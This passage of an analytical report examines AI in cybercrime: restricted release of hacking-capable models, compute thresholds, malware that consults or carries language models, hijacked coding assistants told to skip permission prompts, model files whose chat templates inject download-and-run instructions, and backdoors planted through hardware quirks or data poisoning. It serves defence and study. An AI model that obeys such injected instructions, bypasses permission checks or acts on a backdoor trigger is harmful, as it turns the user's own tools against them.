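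A few months of restricted access can still be valuable if defenders use them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. But Punto Informatico reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by then, or about one for every 14 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and the count may be incomplete because the data come from only 33 organisations. Even so, patching looks much slower than discovery. Another month of restricted access mainly helps organisations that spend it installing patches.

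### Limits on computing power

Governments can also try to limit who has enough chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, under rules it has revised several times. Other laws place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

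These measures affect training far more than use. For a model that uses all of its parameters for every token, training takes roughly

6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Producing one token takes only about 2 × N. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would need about 174 days to train it.

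Running one copy of the finished model takes about eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, enough to hold the weights, which fill 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Someone who wants eight chips can rent them by the hour, while a buyer of 10,000 restricted chips also needs a large building and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from suppliers and governments.

Small models fall outside both kinds of limit. A model with 4 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes 2.4 × 10²³ operations to train, about a fortieth of the European threshold, and can run on an ordinary laptop. If its developer trained it on answers from a much larger model, the threshold does not count the computing used to train the larger one. Once the weights are public, a rule about training places no duties on someone who only downloads them. Chip limits restrict anyone who wants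 to run thousands of copies of a large model at once, so they may affect a state's hacking programme more than a criminal with one target.

### The dispute over open release

The argument against publishing the weights of a very capable model is that the developer loses every later control over it. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable in June when someone found a jailbreak, and bring it back with a new classifier. If the weights had been public, people could have kept the old version and run it without any classifier.

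Supporters of open release reply that restrictions also keep defenders out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that when only 200 organisations have an ability, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". He was welcoming the public release of Fable, a closed model, but his point applies at least as well to open weights, since small firms and volunteers can run them without passing anyone's checks. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

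Open weights also help research. Researchers have to retrain a model to find out whether a safeguard survives retraining, and outsiders can do that freely only if they have the weights. With a closed model, they depend on the developer's permission or on its own account of the results.

Independence may be the strongest argument for openness. Customers around the world lost access to Fable in June because of one government's decision. The same government helps decide who gets Anthropic's highest tier, so a foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid with the best model needs approval through a process that involves Washington. A company can also raise its prices, change a model or close an account, but nobody can do these things to a model file stored on the user's own disk.

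How much danger a release adds depends on what is already public. If a new open model is no more capable than those people can already download, withholding it would protect hardly anyone and would deprive researchers and small companies of a useful tool. The first open model with a dangerous new ability adds more danger, because it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The case for withholding a model also depends on what it helps people do. Defenders can use an open model to find and repair flaws in their software, perhaps before an attack. A model that helps people make a biological weapon offers no comparable benefit, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a patch. For hacking skills, there is a good case for giving vetted defenders a head start and publishing the model later. But a developer can't make its competitors wait too,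 and judging by the measured gap, the head start may be as short as four months.

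## Five ways AI can be hidden in software

People describe five different things as hiding AI in software. In three of them, a criminal gives a hidden program the use of AI without having to steal or build a model. He can open an account with a company that sells access to a model, download an open-weight one, or use whatever AI is already on the victim's computer. In the other two, a model that someone chose to download has malware packed into its file or a harmful behaviour trained into its weights. Defenders have to stop each of the five at a different point.

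| Method | What is hidden | What it depends on | Where defenders can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program consults a company's model | The requests, and what the program does with the answers | An internet connection and an account with the company | At the company, which can close the account, or on the victim's network |
| A program brings its own model | The weights and their purpose | Enough disk space, memory and processing power on the victim's machine | On the machine, when the program installs the model or starts doing harm |
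| A program borrows a model already installed | The requests | A model or assistant that accepts requests from other programs | In the permissions of the installed model |
| A model file contains ordinary malware | The malware | A person or an agent that sets the malware off | At the site that hosts the file |
| The weights contain a backdoor | A behaviour that appears only in certain conditions | The trigger, and usually an agent with permission to act | In the training data, in the weights, or in the agent's permissions |

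### Consulting a company's model

In July 2025 someone posed as ministry officials and emailed Ukrainian government bodies from hijacked accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the emails delivered a program named LAMEHUG by CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team. One version was disguised as an image generator. According to Google's threat researchers, it led the user through the steps of making a picture while it worked in the background.

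Ordinary malware contains the commands it will run, but LAMEHUG got its commands from an AI model. It sent plain-language descriptions of them to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model that Hugging Face offered as an online service, and the model replied with the commands. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists commands for exploring the machine, stealing data and changing the system. A competent programmer could have written all of these in advance, so the model helped the attackers more by varying the commands than by adding new abilities. Commands that differ from one run to the next are harder for antivirus software to recognise.

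In July 2025, CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with medium confidence to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state. *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a note from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, pointed out that CERT-UA had not given its reasons. Outsiders still can't check those reasons, but the attribution became firmer in November 2025, when Google's researchers reported that APT28 was using the program against Ukraine. The MITRE ATT&CK entry, written in April 2026, attributes the program to APT28 without qualification.

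In February 2026 the security company ESET described PROMPTSPY, malware that gives an attacker remote control of an Android phone. It uses Google's Gemini only to stop the user from closing the malicious app. The steps for this differ between phones, so the malware sends Gemini a description of the screen and follows the directions it gets back. The rest of PROMPTSPY works without AI and receives instructions from an ordinary command server. ESET had seen no infections among its customers and thought the program might be an experiment, though someone had apparently set up a website to distribute it.

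*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a program that relies on AI for more of its decisions. It steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows machines. Cisco Talos, the security research group where Fetterman works, named the program and says that, as far as it knows, this is the first publicly documented Windows program of its kind to let a panel of commercial models choose its next step. The program consults up to four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini. Each chooses from a fixed menu of stealing data, injecting code or making the malware permanent on the machine (Help Net Security, *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*). The option with the most votes wins, and DeepSeek's choice breaks ties.

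A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), so the models contribute very little at each step, and ordinary code does the stealing. A program that did all three things in a fixed order would probably be about as harmful. Fetterman puts more weight on the attacker's time, since the program can keep running while its operator sleeps. That does help the attacker, but worms have spread without supervision since the 1980s. CLOSEDQUORUM is more unusual in that it needs no command server, which is one of the first things defenders look for and block.

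Talos could not confirm that anyone had used CLOSEDQUORUM in an attack. The public copy that Fetterman examined had placeholders instead of keys to the four AI services, so he worked out what it does from the code and never saw it complete an attack. Development versions show that the author adds real keys when building each copy. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that Talos thinks the author meant to supply CLOSEDQUORUM to other criminals, each with their own keys. Fetterman also connected the author to posts on criminal forums about credit card fraud.

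Malware of this sort is still rare. According to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026), Fetterman expected to find dozens of documented cases of malware with built-in AI but found only nine families, several of them researchers' demonstrations. Months of searching with a new tool turned up about 20 previously unreported samples. Talos says it has also confirmed other families it has not yet published.

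All three programs share a weakness because another company runs the model and can read every request. CLOSEDQUORUM's requests address the model as an "advanced malware strategist", which a monitor should easily notice. An attacker can choose less obvious wording but still needs a working account. SC Media says refusals, usage limits, badly formed answers and closed accounts could slow or stop an attack. The victim's network administrators have a harder job because they can't simply block AI services that their colleagues use every day. Talos instead advises them to look for an unfamiliar program that contacts several AI companies within a short time.

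An attacker can avoid the AI companies by renting a server and running an open-weight model on it. But then the malware depends on a particular server again, which defenders can find and block in the usual way.

### Bringing a model along

In 2018 IBM researchers built DeepLocker to show how an attacker could benefit from putting a model inside the program itself. DeepLocker was a working video-conferencing program that contained ransomware, which is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The ransomware stayed locked, and the program only made video calls, until a neural network recognised one particular person's face through the webcam.

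The AI in DeepLocker concealed the target. An analyst who finds an ordinary rule in a program, such as "attack if the user's name is Smith", knows whom the attacker is after. DeepLocker instead used a neural network to recognize the target's face, and an analyst can't look up a name in the network's weights. Without the right face, an analyst also couldn't unlock the ransomware to see what it did. IBM built DeepLocker as a warning and did not report any real attack of this kind.

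While DeepLocker's network could only recognise a face, ransomware built in 2025 by researchers at New York University left most of the attack to a language model. The program contained written instructions, which it sent to a local copy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model explored the machine, picked out valuable files, wrote the code to copy or encrypt them, and composed a ransom note to suit the victim. The researchers reported that a complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would cost around 70 cents with a leading commercial model but incur no fee with an open-weight one.

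The researchers had uploaded the program to a public malware-scanning site as part of their tests. ESET found it there in August 2025, named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known ransomware powered by AI. The file contained everything the program would do to a victim, but it didn't identify the program as research. ESET suspected that the program was a demonstration or unfinished, but learned who had written it only when the university came forward.

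The prototype sent its instructions to Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, rather than containing a model itself. Ollama could be on the victim's machine or on a server the attacker controlled. To avoid using a server, the attacker would also have to install the model's weights on the victim's machine. The weights take up about 13 gigabytes, nearly 800 times as much as CLOSEDQUORUM's 16.4 megabytes. Most home computers would struggle to run a model of that size, and a smaller model would be less capable.

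The program is larger, but the attacker no longer depends on anyone else. No AI company sees the requests or can close the attacker's account. The program can even work without an internet connection, though it then can't send stolen files anywhere. Defenders therefore have to stop it on the machine itself. The owner may notice a large download, a full disk or a processor that is busy for no apparent reason. Security software can also watch for harmful behavior, such as rapidly encrypting thousands of documents, which looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the code.

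### Borrowing a model that is already there

An attacker can avoid the large download if the victim's computer already has a model, as more and more do. Google's Chrome browser can install Gemini Nano, a small model that takes up several gigabytes, and lets web pages use it for tasks such as summarising text. Browser extensions can send it their own prompts. Apple and Microsoft offer similar models in their operating systems for other companies' apps to use.

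The best-known attack of this type used programming assistants rather than a browser's model. In August 2025 attackers slipped malware into Nx, a widely used set of tools for programmers. The malware looked for AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on each victim's machine. When it found one, it told the assistant to search for files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets, and to skip the usual requests for permission.

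These assistants sent their requests to models in AI companies' data centres, so the attackers were using their victims' accounts as well as their software. This suited the attackers better than CLOSEDQUORUM's method because they needed no keys of their own, and the requests came from real customers' accounts through the companies' own programs. An AI company could close a suspicious account, but it would be the victim's account.

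An installed assistant is more useful to an attacker than a browser's model, even if both give equally good answers, because it already has permission to read files and run commands. A browser's model only returns text, so the malware needs its own way to act on it. The companies that supply these models can therefore do a lot to prevent abuse by deciding which programs may send requests, logging those requests, requiring a person to approve risky actions, and preventing other programs from switching that requirement off. Owners can help by removing assistants they no longer use.

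### Ordinary malware in a model file

A downloaded model can also carry malware that has no AI in it. Most people who run models at home download them as GGUF files, which store the weights together with other information needed to run the model. This includes the chat template, which arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text that the model receives. The user doesn't normally see this text.

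Düzgün (2026) reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the security project Malspark searched all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000. Two people or groups, using the names Mir2k and timdedid, seem to have been responsible.

Mir2k's two files each contained a Windows program that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. The program sat in a part of the file that model-running software ignores, so the model worked normally and the malware did nothing by itself. On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat templates to make the model begin its answers with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. Timdedid's three files had no such program. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction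 telling the model to download and run a script. This works only on an agent with a command line, because the attack uses the victim's own AI to run the script.

The figure of 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is too high, as the report itself makes clear. It comes from 2,428 downloads, but one person may download a file several times, and downloading a file doesn't by itself infect a machine. People who downloaded Mir2k's files before 26 November got the malware without the instruction that sets it off, and those who downloaded the later version would still have had to run the command. Nobody has published a count of the machines that the attackers took over. The count of five malicious models on the site, however, may be too low, because the search could find only the tricks it was designed to recognise.

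KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that all five repositories had been disabled by 29 November. One of timdedid's files was still available that day from Ollama's own collection, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick did not download the model to check it, but the file's digital fingerprint matched the one in Malspark's report. Removing a model from one website therefore does little about copies elsewhere, including those already on people's computers.

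At least one earlier case went unnoticed for much longer. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covered two models whose files ran hidden code as soon as someone opened them, giving an outsider access to the machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them, and they had apparently been on the site for more than eight months. The company that found them thought they looked more like a test of the method than a serious campaign. These models used an older file format that can contain instructions for the computer to run. Newer formats are meant to hold only data, which is why Mir2k needed a person to run a command.

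The attack with the most downloads used a simpler trick. In May 2026 someone copied the description of a real OpenAI model, Privacy Filter, and published an imitation under a similar name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation reached more than 200,000 downloads, about 80 times as many as the five GGUF models together. The model was only bait, and the malware came through a separate script, which downloaded a password-stealing program when a Windows user ran it.

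Mir2k and timdedid also used bait, giving most of their models names that included "uncensored" or a similar word, meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. People who want such a model usually can't get it from the company that made the original, so they download a stranger's version. The hosting site can best protect them because it can check each file once, before thousands of people download it.

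### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is part of a model's weights, so unlike malware attached to the model, it can't be removed without changing them. The model behaves normally until a certain condition occurs, then does what the attacker trained it to do.

In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor that activates only on certain hardware. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes how CertiK ran a Qwen model with identical weights on a MacBook and on a server with an Nvidia chip, and gave it the message "hello Mr Andersen" on both. The model returned a polite greeting on the server, but on the MacBook it requested a command that opened the Calculator app.

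The cause is a small difference in arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and they don't all treat extremely small ones the same way. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the server gave the correct answer, 2⁻¹²⁹, but the Mac gave zero. This mismatch normally has no noticeable effect on a model, but CertiK trained its model so that the mismatch determined whether the harmful behaviour appeared.

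Calculator is a traditional harmless stand-in for malware, and the agent had permission to run commands. The serious problem is for safety testing, because a company might test a downloaded model thoroughly on its servers, find nothing wrong, and then give it to employees who use Macs. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) recommends auditing a model on the machines where it will run.

*FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) had described a similar backdoor in June, before CertiK did, and showed it on a wider range of equipment, including chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Alibaba. The model wrote programs with exploitable security flaws on the hardware the attacker had chosen, and behaved well elsewhere. Such a flaw could do more damage than an open Calculator app, because it would end up in software that other people use.

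An attacker can also plant a backdoor without handling the weights, by poisoning the text that a model learns from. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This held for every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

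Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed share of the training text. If the share is s and the text has D tokens, the attacker has to supply

s × D

tokens, and the job gets harder as models grow. At a share of one in a thousand, a model trained on 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned ones. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's text. Anyone could write that much and put it on a website, though the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that filters will leave it in. Gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than stealing data. Whether 250 documents would be enough to teach a large commercial model something subtler is still unknown.

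Poisoning a model during fine-tuning takes even fewer examples. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo needed as few as 90, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). Their trigger was the length of the text. In one test, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried in 75% of trials to email the whole conversation to someone else. The user had only kept talking, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would find nothing. Further training on an unrelated task did not reliably remove the backdoor, which still worked about 40% of the time.

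Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer in cybersecurity, poisoned an open-weight model with ten examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that she spent less than $100 and about an hour, and that the model then reliably wrote programs that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. The figures of 250, 90 and 10 aren't directly comparable, because the first experiment mixed its documents into the whole of a model's original training text, while the other two started with a finished model and a much smaller set of examples. But a criminal could produce enough documents or examples for any of these attacks, and a government could do so even more easily.

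An attacker who can edit a model's file doesn't need to retrain the model. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* describes work by Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, who altered ten calculating units in a model with eight billion parameters. He then gave the model a server to repair. It worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a common error message, the model issued a command to download and run a program from outside.

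A digital fingerprint can reveal this sort of editing, because changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. The user needs the original's fingerprint for comparison and has to trust the developer who published it. The method doesn't help if the training data was already poisoned, or with the thousands of modified models that hobbyists share, since their weights are supposed to differ from the original.

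Finding a backdoor in the weights themselves is harder. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for triggers a poisoned model has memorised. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and that Microsoft doesn't claim it catches every kind of backdoor. It seems poorly suited to cases where the trigger is the length of a conversation or the make of a chip, because there is no secret phrase to find.

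Researchers created all of these backdoors, and the Calculator app opened only because an agent carried out the model's request. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can run it in a sandbox without passwords or internet access, where most of these backdoors could do little damage. The backdoors that put flaws into programs could still do harm if nobody found the flaws before the code was used elsewhere.

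### A model that nobody noticed

A browser can install a four-gigabyte AI model that its user didn't ask for and doesn't notice until months later, when her disk is nearly full. Google's installation of Gemini Nano through Chrome fits this description. Technically, the browser is a program that brought its own model, and someone who looked only at the files might not be able to tell it from malware. Few people, however, would put Chrome in the same category as ransomware.

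Concealment isn't a very reliable way to distinguish the model from malware, though it is the obvious one. Google describes the model in its public documentation, and a company that manages its employees' browsers can set a policy that stops the download. So Google hasn't kept the model secret, even if many users have never heard of it. Nearly all software also has parts that its users don't know about, such as the component that decodes images, and nobody considers those maliciously hidden, so users' unawareness of a component isn't enough to make it malware.

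Purpose separates the two cases better. Chrome uses its model for things like warning people about scams, while LAMEHUG used one to steal from the user. Malware is usually defined by its purpose, as software written to act against the interests of the person whose machine runs it. But purpose is hard to establish from a file, as ESET found with the New York prototype. Purpose can also change, because an update to the program that sends requests to a model can switch the same model from summarising web pages to searching the user's messages.

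Purpose doesn't settle every case. A company could release a free game that runs a model on its players' computers at night to translate documents for paying customers, and the company could keep the money. The translations harm nobody and the game steals no data, but the players pay for the electricity and wear out their machines for a business they know nothing about. If the company had asked them first, perhaps offering the game free in exchange, there would be little to object to.

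The game example suggests that consent matters, but clicking "I agree" can't be enough. The officials who opened LAMEHUG's image generator also chose to run it to make pictures, but they didn't agree to let someone search their computers. Consent therefore counts only for what the publisher has honestly described in a place where people are likely to read it. A sentence about translation on page 40 of the game's terms would not meet that standard, and a page of documentation for programmers is not much better for telling ordinary users about four gigabytes on their disks.

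Whether a program is malware depends on its purpose, and whether its publisher has treated the owner fairly depends on consent, so a program can pass one test and fail the other. On this view the browser's model isn't malware, but a user who was never clearly asked has a reasonable complaint, especially if she deletes the file and the browser downloads it again. Concealment is best treated as evidence, because a publisher with nothing to hide has little reason to give a model a misleading name, disguise its activity or make it hard to remove.

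The browser's model also makes deliberately hidden models harder to spot. When hardly any home computers had a language model, several gigabytes of weights would have been suspicious in themselves. Browsers and operating systems now routinely install such files, so an owner who finds one has to work out which program installed it and what that program uses it for.

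## How capable a hidden model can be

A hidden model has to fit on the victim's disk and in memory, and run fast enough to be useful. Two simple rules show how much these requirements limit an attacker.

### Size and speed

The space a model takes up, in bytes, is roughly

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. People who run models at home often compress them to about 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 0.75 GB, one with 26 billion takes up 13 GB, and one with a trillion takes up 500 GB. Real files are a little larger. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, lists a model with 26 billion parameters at 14 GB and one with 27 billion at 15 GB.

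The second rule concerns speed. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so the computer has to read the whole set of weights from memory each time. On a home computer this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The number of tokens per second therefore can't exceed

memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where the bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from memory each second. The table applies both rules to a laptop with a bandwidth of 100 GB a second and an internet connection of 100 megabits a second. The last column uses the 23,000 tokens that New York University's ransomware prototype needed for a complete attack, and assumes that the model has to write all of them.

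| Dense model at 4 bits | Size | Download time | Highest possible speed | Time for 23,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.75 GB | 1 minute | 133 tokens a second | 3 minutes |
| 26 billion parameters | 13 GB | 17 minutes | 7.7 tokens a second | 50 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 11 hours | 0.2 tokens a second | 32 hours |

The bottom row is too generous, because no ordinary laptop has 500 GB of memory. The laptop would have to read the weights from its disk, which is many times slower.

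Real speeds come fairly close to the ceiling. A dense model with 70 billion parameters reads about 40 GB per token. On an expensive MacBook Pro with a bandwidth of 546 GB a second, the ceiling is 13.7 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives an actual speed of 8 to 12.

Some models avoid much of this reading. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into sections and uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, so it produces 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same MacBook. It still takes up 63 GB, because it may need any section for the next token. An attacker who chose such a model would get faster answers but would have much more data to hide.

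A 0.75 GB file could easily go unnoticed in the installer of a game or a video editor, since many of these are already larger. A 13 GB file could go unnoticed only in something like a big modern game, where a 100 GB download is normal. Running it would be harder to hide, because it would take up most of a 16 GB laptop's memory and slow everything else down. Users would notice a 500 GB file, which is more than many laptops can store. An attacker could try to split a large model across many infected machines, but the machines would then have to exchange data for every token.

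A model hidden on an ordinary home computer will probably have a few billion parameters at most. A gaming computer with a powerful graphics card could run one with 20 or 30 billion while its owner was away. Three studies from the second half of 2026 give some idea of what the smaller models can do for an attacker.

### Writing two short programs

In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) studied whether malware could carry a model and have it write code on the victim's machine. They tested seven open-weight models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Each model had to write two short programs, one that lists the files on a computer and one that lets an outsider connect to it. The researchers asked for both programs in Python, a very common programming language, and in Lua, a less common one.

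They drew ten programs for each request and reported the chance that at least one of five would work. If c of the ten work, that chance is

1 − C(10 − c, 5) / C(10, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from n. With two working programs out of ten, it comes to 78%, so a model that usually fails can still get a high score. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters.

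| Task | Plain request | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files, Python | 72% | 99.8% | 100% |
| List files, Lua | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Remote connection, Python | 5% | 43% | 100% |
| Remote connection, Lua | 0% | 90% | 99% |

Every model with fewer than 300 million parameters scored zero. A model with 500 million did about as well as the largest one when asked simply to list files in Python, but its score fell from 81% to 20% when it was given step-by-step instructions. Even the largest model's score on the same task fell from 72% to zero when it was told which software libraries to avoid.

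The near-perfect scores are less alarming than they look. An attacker who can spell out every step of a program has already done most of the work of writing it, and the finished program would be a few thousand bytes long and work every time. The model's advantage is that its code varies from one victim to the next, like LAMEHUG's commands, but its file is about 46 times the size of CLOSEDQUORUM, even at 4 bits per parameter.

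Hortea and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable enough to replace handwritten malware and are still too demanding for widespread use in it. A laptop can run the largest of them at up to 133 tokens a second, but a program that suddenly takes up a lot of memory and keeps the processor busy may attract attention, which malware has to avoid. The researchers ran the models uncompressed on a server chip with 32 GB of memory, so they did not measure how well a compressed version would work on a victim's laptop.

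Their results may understate what is now possible. They used the models as published, without further training, and the Qwen2.5-Coder family dates from 2024. A newer model of the same size would probably do better.

### Breaking into a practice machine

An attacker would get more from a model that could run an attack by itself. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, August 2026) describes a remote access trojan, malware that gives an outsider control of a machine, in which a small model makes the outsider's decisions. The researchers tested only the decision-making and did not build the trojan. Their model had eight billion parameters and ran on the attacker's side of an isolated laboratory network.

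The target was Metasploitable2, a machine that its makers filled with security faults so that students could practise on it. An ordinary program scanned the machine and ranked the services it found, such as file transfer and email, by how promising they looked. The model then had to break into each one. Over three runs it attempted 55 of these tasks and completed six (10.9%). The average run lasted just over four minutes.

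The six successes came from the same two services in each run. Both had a fault so obvious that the scan pointed to a single action. The model failed wherever it had to work out an intermediate step. It invented commands, misread the results, and treated some failures as progress.

Even the successes may owe little to the model. The ranking program had already put one of the two services at the top of its list, and You and colleagues admit that a simple script working down the list, which they did not test, might have done just as well. The model's training data may also have included published solutions to Metasploitable, which teachers have used since 2010. However, the researchers counted only full access as a success, so the 10.9% excludes partial progress that might help a human attacker.

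They argue that a success rate of one in ten could still be dangerous, since an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Twenty independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success, but these attempts were not independent. The model succeeded at the same two tasks and failed at the same others every time, so repeating the attack on one machine would not have helped. Trying it on thousands of machines would find the ones with an equally obvious fault, but criminals already have scanning programs that do this without AI.

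### Using the model in Chrome

The size of a model matters less to an attacker if it is already on the victim's computer. In *Living off the Local Model*, a study from the US Army Cyber Institute and Nvidia, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) examined what an intruder could do with Gemini Nano, the 2 to 4 GB model that Chrome downloads. They assumed the intruder could already run programs as an ordinary user. Google does not treat this use of the model as a fault in Chrome, because someone with that access can do anything the user can.

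They first tested skills that a thief might want. In a set of 500 files, half of which contained passwords or similar secrets, the model found 93% of the files with secrets. Only 65% of the files it flagged contained secrets, but the files without secrets had been chosen to be misleading. When those were replaced with more ordinary files, the figure rose to 90%. The model also did well at detecting personal information in emails and classified 98% of a set of simple photographs correctly.

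Real computers are less favourable to the thief because very few of their files contain secrets. Suppose 100 files out of 10,000 do. If half the files in the test with ordinary files also contained secrets, the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 93 of the 100 files with secrets and roughly 1,000 harmless ones. The thief could still skip nine tenths of the files. The search would take about four hours at 1.4 seconds per request, the speed Fleshman and Lucas measured on a laptop with a graphics chip.

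They then staged a small theft on their own machine. The model had to read a password from a picture of a sticky note, use it to open an encrypted archive, work out which of five files contained a secret key, and copy that file to a folder. Given only the goal of recovering any credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials. When the researchers gave it a numbered plan and a program tracked its finished steps, it succeeded in 82% of trials (41 of 50).

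Nine trials with the plan failed. In two, the model found the key but copied the wrong file. In the other seven, it misread the password at first, and by the time it got the password right, it had too few of its 20 permitted steps left to finish.

### Why planning fails first

In the Chrome study, the model could usually carry out a step but often could not decide on the next one. Carrying out a step takes little more than the text immediately in front of the model. In a standard test of tool use, Gemini Nano filled in a request correctly 90% of the time when it had one suitable tool and 92% when it had to choose among several. It did worst when none of the tools suited the task, making up a plausible request in a quarter of these cases when it should have done nothing.

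Planning requires the model to keep track of what it has done, identify which results matter, and detect when it has finished. With the open goal, Gemini Nano sometimes found the key but did not go on to copy the file, and spent its remaining steps on unnecessary actions. It can take in only 9,216 tokens at a time, and the record of a long operation soon fills that space. The checklist helped because an ordinary program tracked the model's progress.

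Mistakes also add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from an error, it completes n steps with probability

pⁿ

If a model has a 95% chance of getting each step right, its chance of getting every step right is 81% for four steps and 36% for 20. A person can usually recover from a mistake, but the model in the experiment by You and colleagues was especially bad at this. When the controlling program told it that an approach had failed, it often tried the same command again in slightly different words.

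With a written plan, a person makes the hardest decisions, but that person has to know what the model will find. The plan in the Chrome study included an instruction to read the password off the sticky note on the desk, which an intruder who had never seen the desk could not have written. The 82% figure shows how well the model follows a plan by someone who knows the machine. For an unfamiliar machine, 60% is a better guide, and even that is probably too high, because the researchers had made sure that the password, the archive and the right tools were all there.

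Plans help only if the model can follow them, as the falling score of the 500-million-parameter model showed. For now, the easiest models to hide need the most detailed instructions, which reduces their advantage over an ordinary program.

### How quickly ability reaches home computers

These limits apply to the small models of 2026 and may not last long. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of its examples is a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, released in July 2025. It scored 53 on an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

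Most of the progress comes from better models rather than better computers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. On a later version of the same index, the score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Capable models also come in smaller files now, which matters as much as the higher score to anyone who wants to hide one. The top model in 2026 took up 81 GB, but Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 at only 15 GB. The best model of May 2024 needed about 40 GB to score 10.

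Home computers are improving too. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) finds that the memory of consumer chips suitable for AI grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, doubling about every 22 months.

If Epoch AI's estimate still held in December 2026, a good gaming computer could run a model about as strong as the best ones from between December 2025 and June 2026. This would be worrying, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within that period. But there are several reasons to think the real lag is longer, at least for hacking.

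Epoch AI itself warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Hacking skill also seems to spread more slowly than general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models, which are often too large for a home computer, 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber tasks. Its May estimate of the general gap was about four months.

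The estimate also assumes an expensive graphics card, which most victims don't have. An attacker who wants to infect office laptops needs a model that runs on nearly all of them, and that model would be weaker than the best one a gaming computer can run.

### A hidden model or a command server

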